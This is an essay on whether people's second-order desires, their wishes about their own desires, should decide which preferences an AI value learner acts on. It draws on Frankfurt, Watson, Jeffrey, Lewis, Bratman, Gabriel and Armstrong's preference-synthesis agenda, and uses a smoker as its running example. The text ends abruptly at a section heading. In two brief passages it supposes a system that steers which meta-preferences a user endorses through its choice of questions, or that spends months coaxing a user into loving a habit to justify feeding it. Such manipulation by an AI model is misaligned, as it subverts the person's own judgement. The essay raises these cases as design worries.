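# Second-order desires as the authority for correcting inferred preferences

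## Second-order desires and the problem they are meant to solve

A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some other desire. For example, a smoker may buy a pack of cigarettes every day, want to be healthy, and wish that her craving did not influence what she does. Her craving and her wish for health are first-order desires, which concern actions or states of the world. Her wish about the craving is a second-order desire because it concerns another of her desires. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt observed in 1971 that people may "want to have (or not to have) certain desires and motives" (quoted in Peeters, *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*).

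Researchers in artificial intelligence have since applied the idea to systems that infer what people want from what they do. Such a system will also pick up people's cravings, prejudices and habits. Some proposals would use people's preferences about their own preferences to decide which of the inferred preferences the system should act on.

Meta-preference is the wider term, covering any preference about preferences, at the second level or higher, including preferences about how to combine the ones below. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from the third level: people settle conflicts among their preferences differently depending on circumstances and how the issue is presented, yet they seem to want their ethics to be consistent. To endorse a preference is to approve of it in oneself, and to disown it is to disapprove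 of it, as people do when they find sexist or racist instincts in themselves and wish they did not have them.

### Two readings of the same purchases

Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act in accordance with human preferences, values or intentions. One approach is value learning, which means building systems that learn what people want so that programmers don't have to specify it. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares motivates this approach with the worry that a superintelligent machine will act as its makers programmed it, which may not match what they intended. The approach is still in use. According to *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which criticises it, much of the safety literature is about inferring preferences from behaviour or feedback and then optimising for them.

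Inverse reinforcement learning is a standard way to infer preferences from behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The inverse method starts from the behaviour and looks for a reward function, a rule that scores actions and outcomes, under which the behaviour makes sense. To do this, it must assume some rule for how people get from what they want to what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann call that assumed rule the planner.

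The usual planning model assumes that a person picks the best option, apart from random errors. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models this by making the probability of an action grow exponentially with the product of its expected utility and a noise parameter. When the parameter is zero, the person chooses at random, and as it rises, she gets closer to always choosing the best option.

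Random slips are a poor explanation for smoking a pack a day, so a learner with this planner will infer that the smoker values smoking, and its predictions will look excellent. Evans and colleagues raise the case of someone who smokes daily while wishing to quit, and warn that a model can predict such a person well and still fail to identify what she values.

Some invented numbers show how that can happen. Suppose that the smoker values a cigarette at 2 and the eventual damage to her health at −1, and gives the same weight to now and later. Buying has a net value of +1, so she buys. Now suppose instead that she values the cigarette at 2 and the damage at −6, that the damage arrives after a delay of 5, and that she multiplies the value of anything at delay *d* by 1/(1+*d*). At the counter, she values the damage at −6/6, or −1, so buying again has a net value of +1 and she buys. Ten steps earlier,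 she valued the cigarette at 2/11 (about 0.18) and the damage at −6/16 (about −0.38), so she preferred not to buy. Her purchases are the same in both cases, but a helpful system should keep her supplied in the first and help her quit in the second.

The shrinking rule in the second case is hyperbolic discounting, a common model of temptation. In Evans and colleagues' example, a person chooses $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days.

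They built this rule into a learner and had it watch a simulated diner with a donut store and a vegetarian cafe in reach. Over three episodes, the diner chose donuts twice and the cafe once. A learner without the rule inferred a preference for donuts and had to treat one episode as noise. The learner with the rule slightly favoured the opposite conclusion, giving a probability of 0.59 that the diner preferred the cafe. They also asked 120 people to explain similar behaviour, and explanations involving temptation got the highest ratings, but these people had already seen two episodes that suggested a taste for the cafe.

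The planner that Evans and colleagues supplied reversed the verdict. They had decided in advance to treat steep discounting as a deviation from what the diner wants, but another modeller could have treated it as one of the diner's preferences. The view that addicts choose rationally has serious defenders, including the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy, who published "A theory of rational addiction" in 1988. Alignment papers such as *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) still cite their paper.

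A modeller who accepts the hyperbolic explanation must still assume or fit the discount rate, as *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) points out. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) adds that there are several ways to formalise hyperbolic discounting. They differ, for instance, on whether the smoker foresees on Sunday that she will give in on Monday or expects to hold firm.

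*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that behaviour alone, however much of it is observed, cannot separate an agent's reward from its planner, the process that turns the reward into actions. Somebody has to add what the paper calls normative assumptions, which settle what counts as a preference and what counts as a bias. The programmer or a panel of doctors could supply them, but the proposal here is to get them from the smoker.

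### Letting the person decide what counts as a bias

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, stated the idea plainly in a short post called *Learning (meta-)preferences*, published on 27 July 2016. He began by criticising cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that the human knows the true reward function and wants to maximise it. Armstrong argued that when people say one thing and do another, an AI built on this assumption could legitimately take either their words or their actions as the truth, and that nothing in the design favours either.

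His remedy was to have the AI model meta-preferences explicitly and make following them part of its goal. The model has two ingredients: the preferences that behaviour reveals, and a bias term that adjusts them. The person's higher-order preferences determine the bias term entirely. "Something only counts as a bias if the human endorses it as a bias," he wrote, and he added that this could happen at any level. (Endorsing something as a bias amounts to disowning it as a preference.)

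In the smoker's case, the system infers a strong preference for cigarettes from her daily purchases. It then looks for evidence of what she thinks of that preference, finds that she wishes she didn't have it, and classifies the craving as a bias. If she had liked being a smoker, the system would have accepted the preference it inferred from the same purchases.

Armstrong sorts the things a person might object to into two categories. An unendorsed factor is an influence on her decisions that she would rather not have, such as a prejudice or a bias caused by worry. A decision desideratum is a property that she wants her decisions to have but that they lack. His example is short-term consistency over time. The smoker has both kinds of objection: she disowns her craving, and she would also like a resolution made on Sunday to last until Monday. Armstrong concedes that the division is not sharp,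 since one could also describe inconsistency over time as the influence of an unendorsed factor, time itself.

These complaints usually depend on facts. The smoker objects to her craving because cigarettes damage her lungs, and if someone invented a harmless cigarette, she might be content to keep the craving. In a later note, *Conditional meta-preferences*, Armstrong wrote that he generally thinks of meta-preferences this way. A system that recorded only "she does not want the craving" would therefore miss that her objection depends on the harm.

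The rule is attractive because it does not require programmers to have a theory of addiction. However, the system can correct only what the person disowns. Armstrong's own list of awkward cases includes addicts who want to remain addicts, though if they had never started, they might have wanted not to become addicted. If such an addict approves of her craving at every level, the bias term is empty and the system buys her cigarettes. Whether this is a defect depends on whether one thinks a person can be wrong about her own addiction. The rule in its plain form does not allow for that possibility.

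The opposite problem also arises. A reward function presupposes consistent choices, so someone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Human choices are often inconsistent. Armstrong expected that an AI would have to assume ridiculous theories to make them fit, and that people would then disown many of the factors it proposed. He jokingly gave the example of a system that models the position of Venus as affecting someone's smoking. Some of the biases that people reject would therefore be artefacts of the modelling and reveal little about the people.

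For simplicity, Armstrong let higher-order preferences take precedence over all lower ones, but he noted that a desire to stop procrastinating is good only if it does not reduce imagination too much. In a footnote to their paper six years later, he, Franklin and their co-authors warned that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong first-order preference. By then he had also developed the idea into a research agenda on preference synthesis, which combines many partial and conflicting preferences into one utility function. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes this as broadly a kind of inverse reinforcement learning.

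### What else a system could align with

The smoker's second-order desire is one of several candidates for what an AI should follow. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, distinguishes six main ones, and the smoker's case shows how much they differ.

| Target | The system does | For the smoker |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | what she tells it to do | orders whatever she names, to the letter |
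| Expressed intentions | what she means by it | orders her usual brand in a sensible amount |
| Revealed preferences | what her behaviour shows she prefers | keeps her supplied without her asking |
| Informed preferences | what she would want if rational and informed | depends on whether the craving survives the facts |
| Interests or well-being | what is objectively best for her | steers her off cigarettes, whatever she wants |
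| Values | what it morally ought to do, as she or her society defines it | weighs her health, her freedom and whoever breathes the smoke |

Gabriel objects to each of the first five. Literal obedience gives people what they asked for rather than what they wanted, as happened to King Midas. A system can perfectly understand an intention that is foolish or cruel. Serving someone's interests doesn't settle how to weigh them against other people's claims. He considers values the best option, but they raise the questions of which values to choose and who has the right to choose them.

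Gabriel's objections to revealed preferences matter most here, because Armstrong starts from them and tries to repair them. Gabriel argues that people want things that harm them, for reasons that include addiction and severe hyperbolic discounting. They also have preferences, some of them malicious, about how others should live. And their preferences adapt to their circumstances, so someone who has known little but deprivation may come to want very little.

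Gabriel first tries to repair the problem with informed preferences. He notes that these require a "corrective lens" over the preferences we observe, so the approach is no longer strictly empirical. The same is true of Armstrong's bias term, but the two correct for different things. Informed preferences filter out ignorance and bad reasoning, and Gabriel points out, following Hume, that a person can be fully informed and instrumentally rational and still want what harms her. The smoker has already read the warning on the pack, and more facts may well not weaken her craving. Her own wish to be rid of the craving, however, gives a system some reason to discount it.

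The proposal helps less with Gabriel's other two complaints. Someone who hates his neighbours and is content to hate them has no second-order desire that would correct the hatred. A person whom hardship has taught to want little may approve of her modest wants, in which case her second-order desires are distorted in the same way as her first-order ones. Second-order correction looks most promising when a desire harms the person who has it and she objects to it herself. For whole societies, Gabriel instead proposes fair principles that people with conflicting moral beliefs could each endorse on reflection.

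### Who sets the conditions of an ideal choice

A designer might set aside the smoker's actual second-order desires and ask what she would approve of under better conditions. Approval that would survive more information, time or thought is called reflective endorsement, and many fields define idealised preferences in a similar way. Franklin and colleagues list the typical conditions as rational reflection, full information, no pressure and enough time to think.

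Franklin and colleagues reply that these requirements are themselves meta-preferences. Insisting on calm reflection means preferring the preferences that calm produces, and not everyone does. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives. For them, a procedure that removes emotion and urgency would discard the best evidence of what they want. Deciding whether the smoker is most herself after a month in a quiet clinic or late in the evening among friends requires someone's standard. Franklin and colleagues conclude that the definition of acting in a person's best interests depends on her meta-preferences.

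The argument is effective against anyone who offers idealisation as a neutral alternative to relying on what people think of their own desires, but it is a weaker case for deferring to the smoker's standards. A philosopher could defend full information as a demand of rationality that applies to the smoker whether or not she cares about it, and the example of the emotional chooser does not refute that. Even if every idealisation embodies some meta-preference, the conclusion that it should embody hers requires a further premise about whose standards have authority over a person's life.

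A second-order proposal needs two other things that are easy to confuse with that premise. The first is a reason why the smoker's wish to lose her craving should overrule the craving, since both are hers and the wish might simply be one more thing she wants. This question of authority is mostly philosophical. The second is a procedure, which a designer still needs once the question of authority is settled. It has to specify whether the system deletes the craving or only reduces its weight, and what the system does when her higher-order wishes conflict.

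A system may also struggle to learn what the smoker wishes. Smokers may say that they want to quit because that is the respectable thing to say. Armstrong also worried that an AI could influence which meta-preferences people endorse through its choice of questions, and he suggested relying on data that the AI cannot affect, such as the person's behaviour over the past year. This problem is separate from whether the smoker's wish has authority over her craving, and a system that knew her wish perfectly would still need an argument for obeying it.

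## Why a second-order desire might speak for the person

If the smoker's wish to be rid of her craving is more truly hers than the craving itself, a system working on her behalf has a reason to follow the wish. The theory behind this idea comes from Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), and *Desires and Beliefs* (2014) calls it the most influential account of what makes a desire a person's own. Frankfurt asked what distinguishes persons from other creatures that have desires and make choices, and he answered that persons care which of their desires they act on. He was not writing about welfare or how to help anyone.

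### Frankfurt's three addicts

Frankfurt uses "will" to mean the desire that moves a person to act, or that would move her if she acted. Her will can differ from what she intends. The smoker may firmly intend to walk past the shop, but if her craving moves her to go in, the craving is her will.

Frankfurt uses this definition to separate two meanings of "wanting to want." In his first example, a physician who treats drug addicts thinks he would help them more if he knew how the craving felt. The physician wants to have the craving but has no wish to take the drug, and he might even arrange things so that he couldn't. He has a second-order desire and is content with his will as it is. In the second example, a man wants his desire to concentrate on his work to be the desire that moves him. Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition, because the man wants a particular desire to be his will.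 The man must already have some desire to concentrate, whereas the physician may not yet want the drug at all.

The smoker has a second-order volition if she wants her concern for health to determine what she does at the counter. She may also have a separate desire for the craving to disappear. Someone on a diet may not want to act on her appetite tonight but still be sorry to lose it for good. A system that recorded only that she disowned her appetite might help her get rid of it, even though she wanted to keep it.

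Frankfurt calls a creature without second-order volitions a wanton. He includes all non-human animals that have desires, very young children, and perhaps some adults. A wanton may reason carefully about how to get what it wants, but it doesn't care which of its desires is strongest.

Frankfurt then describes addicts who share the same physiology and all give in to the drug. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and tries everything he can think of to beat it. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to be his will. Frankfurt argues that by forming that volition, the addict identifies with one desire and withdraws from the other. The addict can therefore sensibly say that the force driving him to the drug is not his own, although the desire for it is plainly in him. The wanton addict may have the same conflicting desires, but he does not care which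 one prevails.

The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to renew the craving if it faded. Frankfurt holds that his will is not free, because he would take the drug even if he wanted a different desire to move him. But he takes it freely, because the desire that moves him is also the one he wants to be moved by. Scanlon, in *Reasons and Passions*, explains how both can be true by saying that the addict's desire and his volition match only by coincidence.

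An observer who sees only the drug-taking can't tell these people apart. Under Armstrong's rule, something counts as a bias only if the person endorses it as one. A system following this rule would help the unwilling addict quit, keep the willing addict supplied, and have nothing to correct in the wanton.

Frankfurt says in a footnote that a person may be capricious and irresponsible in forming second-order volitions, and that these volitions express evaluations only in the sense that they are preferences. They need not reflect a moral view or much thought. The unwilling addict's volition therefore shows which of his desires he sides with, but Frankfurt does not claim that he has good reasons for siding with it.

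Gerald Dworkin used the same structure to explain autonomy. In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), he described it as the capacity to reflect on one's first-order desires and to accept them or try to change them in light of higher-order preferences and values. Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. On this view, he was exercising his autonomy when he gave up some of his freedom of movement.

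Dworkin also required that the reflection be the person's own, not undermined by manipulation or deception. Frankfurt's theory has no such requirement. Gary Watson, in his introduction to the 1982 anthology *Free Will*, asks whether the citizens of *Brave New World* might have effective second-order volitions. The state in Aldous Huxley's novel conditions its citizens from infancy to like their lot, so they could want exactly the wills they have. Dworkin's condition gives a reason to deny that they are autonomous, but applying it requires distinguishing education from manipulation, which is hard.

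### Jeffrey's smoker and Lewis's definition of value

Richard Jeffrey, a philosopher and decision theorist, gave the smoker's conflict a formal treatment in "Preferences among Preferences" (1974). As Moutafakis (1987), in *Richard C. Jeffrey's Logic of First and Higher-Order Preferences*, describes it, Jeffrey treats "pref" as a connective that joins two propositions to make a third. Write S for "I smoke". Then "S pref not-S" is a proposition too, one that may be true or false of a person, and she can rank it against others. Jeffrey's smoker prefers smoking to abstaining, and also prefers preferring abstinence:

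- S pref not-S
- (not-S pref S) pref (S pref not-S)

Jeffrey's theory of desirability shows why this is not a contradiction. The desirability of a proposition is the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by how probable each is if the proposition is true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the smoker values the four possible combinations as follows.

| | She smokes | She abstains |
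|---|---|---|
| She prefers smoking | 2 | 0 |
| She prefers abstaining | 1 | 5 |

Abstaining is miserable while she craves a cigarette and excellent once she doesn't. Suppose also that she is 99% sure she prefers smoking, and that people act on their preference 90% of the time. Smoking then has a desirability of about 2.0 and abstaining about 0.4, so she prefers to smoke. But preferring to smoke has a desirability of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0, or 1.8, while preferring to abstain has one of 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1, or 4.6. She would therefore rather have the preference to abstain.

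The conflict depends on her caring about more than whether she smokes. If smoking were worth 2 and abstaining 0 whatever she preferred, preferring to smoke would still score 1.8, but preferring to abstain would score only 0.2. She would then approve of her preference to smoke, because it makes the outcome she ranks higher more likely. In this model, a person disowns a preference when she cares about the preference itself or its effect on her experience.

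*Preference over preferences*, a more recent formal model, applies that concern to the act of choosing. A choice can show what a person prefers, and a person may value giving up one thing for another willingly. The smoker who turns down a cigarette may care about being someone who gives it up willingly, apart from the benefit to her lungs.

Jeffrey's calculation derives both rankings from the same table of values. It describes her conflict precisely but does not let the second-order ranking overrule the first-order one.

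In *Dispositional theories of value* (1989), David Lewis used second-order desires to define value. He held that values are exactly those things that people like us would tend to value under ideal conditions. This definition requires an account of what valuing is, which conditions are ideal and who "we" are. Lewis took valuing to be desiring to desire, rather than just desiring, because an addict may desire his high without valuing it. The ideal condition was the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance, which means imagining vividly and thoroughly what the thing would be like.

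To apply this test, the smoker would have to imagine in detail both a life with the cigarette after dinner and the cough, and a year without either. The relevant evidence is what she would then want herself to want. This could differ from her actual wish at the counter, which may rest on a vague fear of illness and an even less clear idea of life without cigarettes.

Gilbert Harman objected in "Desired Desires" (1993) that wanting to want something is not the same as valuing it. Frankfurt's physician, for example, wants to desire the drug but sees nothing good in taking it. Lewis could reply that only a desire to desire something for its own sake counts, and the physician wants the craving as a means of helping his patients. This reply seems fair, but it makes the test harder to use. A smoker who wants to want to quit because her colleagues look down on smokers also wants that desire as a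 means. A system following Lewis would have to find out why she has her second-order desire before treating it as a sign of what she values.

### Watson's objection

In *Free Agency* (1975), Watson shares Frankfurt's aim of explaining how some wants can be more truly a person's own than others, but he denies that ranking desires by order can do this. He writes that second-order volitions are "themselves simply desires", so adding them to a conflict only increases the number of competing desires. He asks whether someone could be a wanton about her second-order desires, having them without caring which of them prevail, and nothing about their being second-order rules this out.

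As a crude illustration, suppose the smoker's craving has a strength of 5, her desire for health 3, and her wish to be moved by the desire for health 1. If the wish is just one more desire, the desires that favor quitting have a combined strength of 4, and the craving is still stronger. A designer who wants the wish to decide the outcome must give it a special role, and being second-order does not explain why it deserves one.

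Frankfurt had seen part of the difficulty and answered that a decisive commitment leaves no further question at any higher level. Watson found this arbitrary. He also made a more damaging objection. If decisive commitment explains why a desire speaks for the person, he argues, people can commit themselves directly to courses of action without forming desires about desires. The regress and Frankfurt's later answers need separate treatment.

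Watson thinks that people usually start by asking what is most worth doing, rather than by surveying their desires and choosing which should be effective. They may settle on something they had not desired before. The smoker concludes that another decade of cigarettes isn't worth the damage, and for the same reasons she wants to be moved by her concern for health and not by her craving. On his account, her second-order volition is real, but it is a by-product of her judgement about smoking and gets its standing from that judgement.

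If Watson is right, a system should look for the judgement behind a second-order desire. The smoker's statement "I wish I didn't want to smoke" matters because it usually indicates that she judges smoking not to be worth it. Without that judgement, the wish has no special claim to speak for her. Watson's discussion of upbringing shows how someone could have such a wish without the judgement. Someone brought up to believe that divorce is always wrong may still recoil from it after she has come to see no justification for staying married. She could also have absorbed a sense that wanting a divorce is shameful, and so have a second-order desire not to want one, which her own judgement does not support.

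### Judgements and policies

Watson instead bases this authority on the difference between valuing something and desiring it. He describes a woman with a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath, and a losing squash player who wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. Both want to do something in which they see no value at all, not even a little value that other considerations outweigh.

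In milder cases, a person values what she desires but desires it more strongly than she values it. Watson contrasts a man who thinks his sexual desires are the devil's work with one who chooses celibacy because he expects it to be the most fulfilling life for him. The celibate gives up something he regards as good, while the first man would see no loss in abstaining.

The contrast helps a value learner decide whether to delete a disowned preference or only reduce its weight. The smoker could say "I wish I didn't want this" in either of two cases. If she thinks cigarettes have nothing to recommend them and merely feels driven to buy them, deleting the preference fits her values. If she loves the cigarette after dinner but thinks smoking isn't worth it, the system should keep some weight on the preference and perhaps look for a substitute.

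Watson identifies a person's values with the principles and ends that she would say, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", define a good and defensible life. He calls these her valuational system. Together with her factual beliefs, they yield judgements about what to do, all things considered. Her motivational system is whatever actually moves her to act. In Watson's view, she acts freely to the extent that the two systems agree.

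He also explains why this system, rather than some other part of her psychology, should count as her standpoint. She can reject any one of her values, but only by relying on others. If she rejected all of them at once, she would have no standpoint from which to reject them. This is a better answer than Frankfurt's appeal to decisiveness, but it shows only that she needs some standpoint, which could be confused or unfinished.

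Watson admits that it is "something of a fiction" that most people have articulate life plans, and that valuing will not be easy to distinguish from wanting in behavioural terms. Desires can also affect a person's judgements while they last, so the smoker may sincerely believe at the counter that one more pack is worth it. In the 1982 introduction, Watson concedes that the worry about indoctrination applies to his own theory as well as to Frankfurt's, since a thorough conditioning programme could implant values as easily as volitions.

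Judgement also leaves some things open. The smoker might think that a long life without tobacco and a shorter one with it are both defensible, and be unable to say which is better, but she may still choose between them. The philosopher Michael Bratman's account covers this case. He held that people have self-governing policies, which are general intentions about which of their desires to treat as reasons when they decide what to do. The smoker might adopt a policy of giving her craving no weight in her decisions, much as another person has a policy of ignoring anger when she writes to colleagues.

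A policy in this sense is higher-order, since it concerns the role of a desire, but unlike a wish, which may come and go, it commits the person to something. Plans and policies persist from one day to the next, and they let people coordinate what they do now with what they did last month and what they expect to do next year. Bratman argued that their authority comes from this role in organizing a person's life over time. That gives him an answer to the complaint that a second-order desire is only one more desire, because a policy has a function that an ordinary desire lacks.

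A system would need different evidence to identify a policy than to identify a wish. A smoker who sighs that she should quit has expressed a wish, but if she has also thrown out her ashtrays, told her friends and turned down cigarettes for three weeks, she has a policy, or something close to it. The weakness of the account is that people can organise their lives around bad policies. Someone may have resolved at twenty never to treat loneliness as a reason to call anyone, and have kept to it for decades. Keeping to it that long shows that the policy is his, but not that it is good for him.

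### Three meanings of authority

The disagreement so far has been about which attitude has authority, but "authority" can mean several things. Constitutive authority means that the attitude determines what the person stands for. Evidential authority means that it is a better guide than the craving to what is good for her. Procedural authority means that others should defer to it because the matter is hers to decide, even if an outsider would decide it better.

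Frankfurt supports constitutive authority and, given his footnote about caprice, makes no evidential claim. Bratman's policies and Watson's values also have constitutive authority. Watson's values are at least judgements about what is good, which is what they would have to track to have evidential authority. Dworkin's theory best supports procedural authority, because it makes a person's autonomy depend on her own reflection and on how that reflection came about. In Lewis's theory, a person's actual second-order desires are evidence of what she would want to want after imagining the options fully. Jeffrey's formalism is compatible with all of these views without supporting any of them.

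The differences matter when a second-order desire is harmful. A woman with anorexia may disown her hunger and want never to act on it. If her attitude is treated as evidence about what is good for her, it is poor evidence, and her doctors have much better. On the constitutive view, the attitude may really be what she stands for, unless someone can show that the illness formed it and she did not. On the procedural view, it is still her decision, and anyone who wants to set it aside must argue that she is in no condition to make one. A proposal that switches between these views can appear both to protect her good and to respect her choice, when in this case the two conflict.

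The constitutive claim relies heavily on how readers react to the unwilling addict. Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, disputes what that reaction shows. He describes Sandra, who desperately wants another hit of heroin and wishes that she didn't, and notes that many people feel her desire for heroin is no part of her true self. He compares this with a reversed version of the case and argues that the order of her desires does not explain the intuition. Another explanation is that readers think heroin is bad and identify Sandra's true self with whichever side of her opposes it. Readers tend to sympathise with the first-order desire of Huckleberry Finn, who helps a man escape slavery while condemning his own wish to do so. If that explanation is right, the unwilling addict gives much less support to a general rule in favour of second-order desires.

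### From "this desire is mine" to "satisfy it"

Even a complete success for Frankfurt would leave a gap between his conclusion and the one that value learning needs. The full argument would run:

1. The smoker's wish to act on her concern for health is her own in a way that her craving is not.
2. A system acting for someone should satisfy the desires that are her own in preference to conflicting desires that are not.
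3. So the system should help her act on her concern for health, even when that frustrates the craving.

Frankfurt argues for claims like the first, but the second is an extra premise, and his paper contains no argument for it. One version concerns welfare and holds that satisfying a person's own desires benefits her more than satisfying the ones she disowns. Another concerns what others owe her and holds that her own desires have a stronger claim to their help, whether or not she ends up better off.

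The welfare version can draw on theories that define a person's good by what she would desire under better conditions. Murphy (1999) quotes Peter Railton's view that a person's good is "what he would want himself to want" if he looked at his situation fully informed and free of errors in reasoning. This view connects second-order desires directly to welfare. However, Murphy points out that only Railton, among the theorists he quotes, includes second-order desires in the definition. Railton's theory also gives authority to the wants of a fully informed self, so it supports the smoker's actual wish only indirectly, to the extent that she already knows what that self would know.

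There may also be a way to discount cravings without appealing to second-order desires. In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, Heathwood (2019) distinguishes merely being disposed to try to get something, which is wanting it in a behavioural sense, from a more robust kind of wanting that involves genuine attraction. A smoker who reaches for the pack without finding it appealing seems to want it only in the behavioural sense. If only robust wants bear on her welfare, a system can discount this craving without knowing whether she wishes she didn't have it. The two approaches give different results for a smoker who loves her cigarette after dinner but wishes she didn't. Her desire looks robust on Heathwood's distinction, so it would count towards her welfare despite her disapproval.

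Frankfurt's own classification creates a further problem for the welfare version. He counts infants and animals as wantons, which identify with none of their desires, but water is clearly good for a thirsty dog. A desire can therefore matter to a creature's welfare without being its own in Frankfurt's sense. A defender could limit the premise to creatures that take sides among their desires, and to cases where those desires conflict. She would then need to explain why being able to disown thirst should make satisfying it count for less, and the case of the woman with anorexia suggests that it often doesn't.

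The version about what others owe a person avoids these objections because it makes no prediction about welfare. The best argument for it is that somebody has to decide which of the smoker's desires a system serves, and she has a better claim to decide than the programmer or a panel of doctors. This fits Dworkin's view of autonomy and the motive behind Armstrong's rule. But she also seems to be deciding when she asks for cigarettes at the counter. Frankfurt grants that even the unwilling addict who takes the drug satisfies a desire that is literally his own. A system that refuses her request because of her second-order desire overrides one exercise of her agency for the sake of another, and respect for her choices doesn't obviously favour the refusal.

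*Second-Order Preferences and Instrumental Rationality* (2011) argues that second-order preferences bear on an action only insofar as the action helps to change or maintain a first-order preference, and rejects the view that they trump first-order ones. In the Jeffrey example, preferring to abstain scored 4.6 and preferring to smoke 1.8, so the smoker has reason to accept any treatment that would reliably switch her preference and reduce her score by less than 2.8 in the process. While she still has the craving, though, smoking scores 2.0 and abstaining 0.4. A system following this view would find her a clinic, and would also buy her cigarettes if she asked.

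Addiction complicates that division because each cigarette helps sustain the craving. Buying a pack therefore maintains the preference she would like to lose, so her second-order preference does bear on the purchase. It would bear less on a single temptation that leaves no habit behind. The modest form of the premise seems right to me if it drops the idea that second-order desires outrank others simply because they are second-order. A person's wish to change then gives a helper reason to support the change, and how much that reason applies to a particular choice depends on how the choice affects her later desires.

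Even this modest premise needs a condition on how the wish arose. In another footnote, Frankfurt supposes that someone else deliberately made the willing addict addicted, and he holds that both of them may be fully responsible for the drug-taking. The addict's will is still his own, because he wants to have it. By the same reasoning, if a system spent months coaxing a user into loving her habit, the resulting desire would be hers, and the system could then use her approval to justify feeding the habit. Dworkin's requirement that a person's reflection be free of manipulation would disqualify that approval, so a designer who starts from Frankfurt's theory has to add a similar requirement.

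## How meta-preferences change the weight of inferred preferences

If the smoker's wish to lose her craving gives a system some reason to discount the craving, a designer still has to decide by how much. Armstrong proposed different answers between 2016 and 2019. In his early post, the wish completely overrides the craving. A 2018 post uses a formula in which the wish reduces the craving's weight, and his research agenda of June 2019 makes a similar adjustment part of a longer procedure. The procedure starts with a person's thoughts and ends with a utility function, which gives every possible state of the world a score for the system to maximise. According to the Future of Life Institute, the AI does most of the inferring, while people supply the assumptions, the definitions and the method of synthesis.

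### Where the procedure looks for preferences

Behaviour alone can't settle what a person wants, so the agenda looks at how she thinks. People picture situations in small mental models that leave out most of the world. A partial preference is a preference, within one of these models, between two situations that differ in one respect. Armstrong's examples include wishing to be rich rather than poor, and not wanting to walk down an alley for fear of being mugged.

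The smoker might picture tonight with and without a cigarette, and prefer the cigarette. The next morning, out of breath on the stairs, she might picture herself with healthy lungs and prefer that. Because she thinks about the cigarette and her lungs separately, she can have both preferences for years without weighing them against each other.

Counting these comparisons as her preferences is a normative assumption, and Armstrong acknowledges that he chose this definition and that no fact about the world requires it. The definition avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility proof because it uses mental models, which are part of the brain's internal process and not of behaviour. This also means that two people who would behave identically in every situation could have different preferences because they think differently.

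A system would then have to work out which patterns in a brain stand for "cigarette", "lungs" or "me". Armstrong suggests looking for internal variables that predict external ones, so that a pattern stands for cigarettes if it reliably tracks them. He warns that a system with enough freedom could pick contrived patterns that happen to fit.

At any moment, the smoker is thinking about very few of the things she has preferences about. Asking her about the rest can change her preferences or create new ones, so Armstrong limits the procedure to "one-step hypotheticals", which are questions that take a person only a short way from her present state of mind. "If the shop had run out tonight, would you be annoyed or relieved?" would qualify, unless it followed an hour of conversation about her father's lung cancer. In the ideal version, the system predicts her answers to millions of these questions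 without asking most of them.

The limit also applies to conditional preferences, such as wanting to accept a philosophical view if someone makes a convincing case for it. Armstrong allows these only when the condition could be met with a small amount of information that is unlikely to manipulate the person. Otherwise a system could get around the limit by finding a long argument that would persuade them of almost anything. The disadvantage is that some people discover what they think of their smoking only by talking about it for an hour, and the limit would exclude views reached this way.

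Each partial preference also has a weight, which measures how strongly the person holds it relative to her others. Armstrong would reduce the weight of preferences about extreme situations, such as what to do if plants were conscious, because people's concepts may not work there. He would do this even if the person felt completely certain, so the designer adjusts her preferences before considering her meta-preferences.

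### From many preferences to one score

The agenda next groups similar preferences together and extends each group to every possible world. A fear of muggers in one alley might become a general aversion to violence and theft. Armstrong thought that standard machine learning could do much of this. A reader objected that he valued positive conscious experiences but did not know how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system was having one, and doubted that machine learning could tell either. Armstrong agreed that it could not yet do this, but said the problem belonged to the earlier step of working out what people's concepts refer to.

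The preferences must then be put on a common scale. The smoker's taste for cigarettes might be measured in packs per week and her concern for health in years of life, so adding the two would be meaningless. In a worked example about population ethics, Armstrong uses min-max normalisation, which rescales each preference so that the gap between the best and worst results the person could achieve by that preference is the same size for all of them.

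This has odd effects. Suppose the smoker's choices could change her healthy lifespan by at most 10 years, so that each year is worth a tenth of the health scale. If a new treatment raised the maximum to 40 years, each year would be worth a fortieth, and a year of health would count for a quarter as much against her cigarettes, even though she had not changed her mind about anything. One of Armstrong's readers similarly objected that two people with the same values would get different utility functions if one were more capable. Armstrong conceded that the method has no particularly nice properties, but said he knew of no better one.

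Finally, the system multiplies each preference by its weight and adds up the results. Armstrong expects the sum to produce compromises, because preferences rarely oppose each other completely. His example is an altruist with murderous tendencies who does charity work and plays aggressive online games.

The procedure also filters out preferences based on mistaken beliefs. If the smoker smokes because she wrongly thinks it makes her friends respect her, the system keeps her preference for respect and drops her preference for smoking. The procedure does not filter out malice, and Armstrong accepts that a bigoted or selfish person will get a bigoted or selfish utility function.

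### Why Armstrong calls the result a construction

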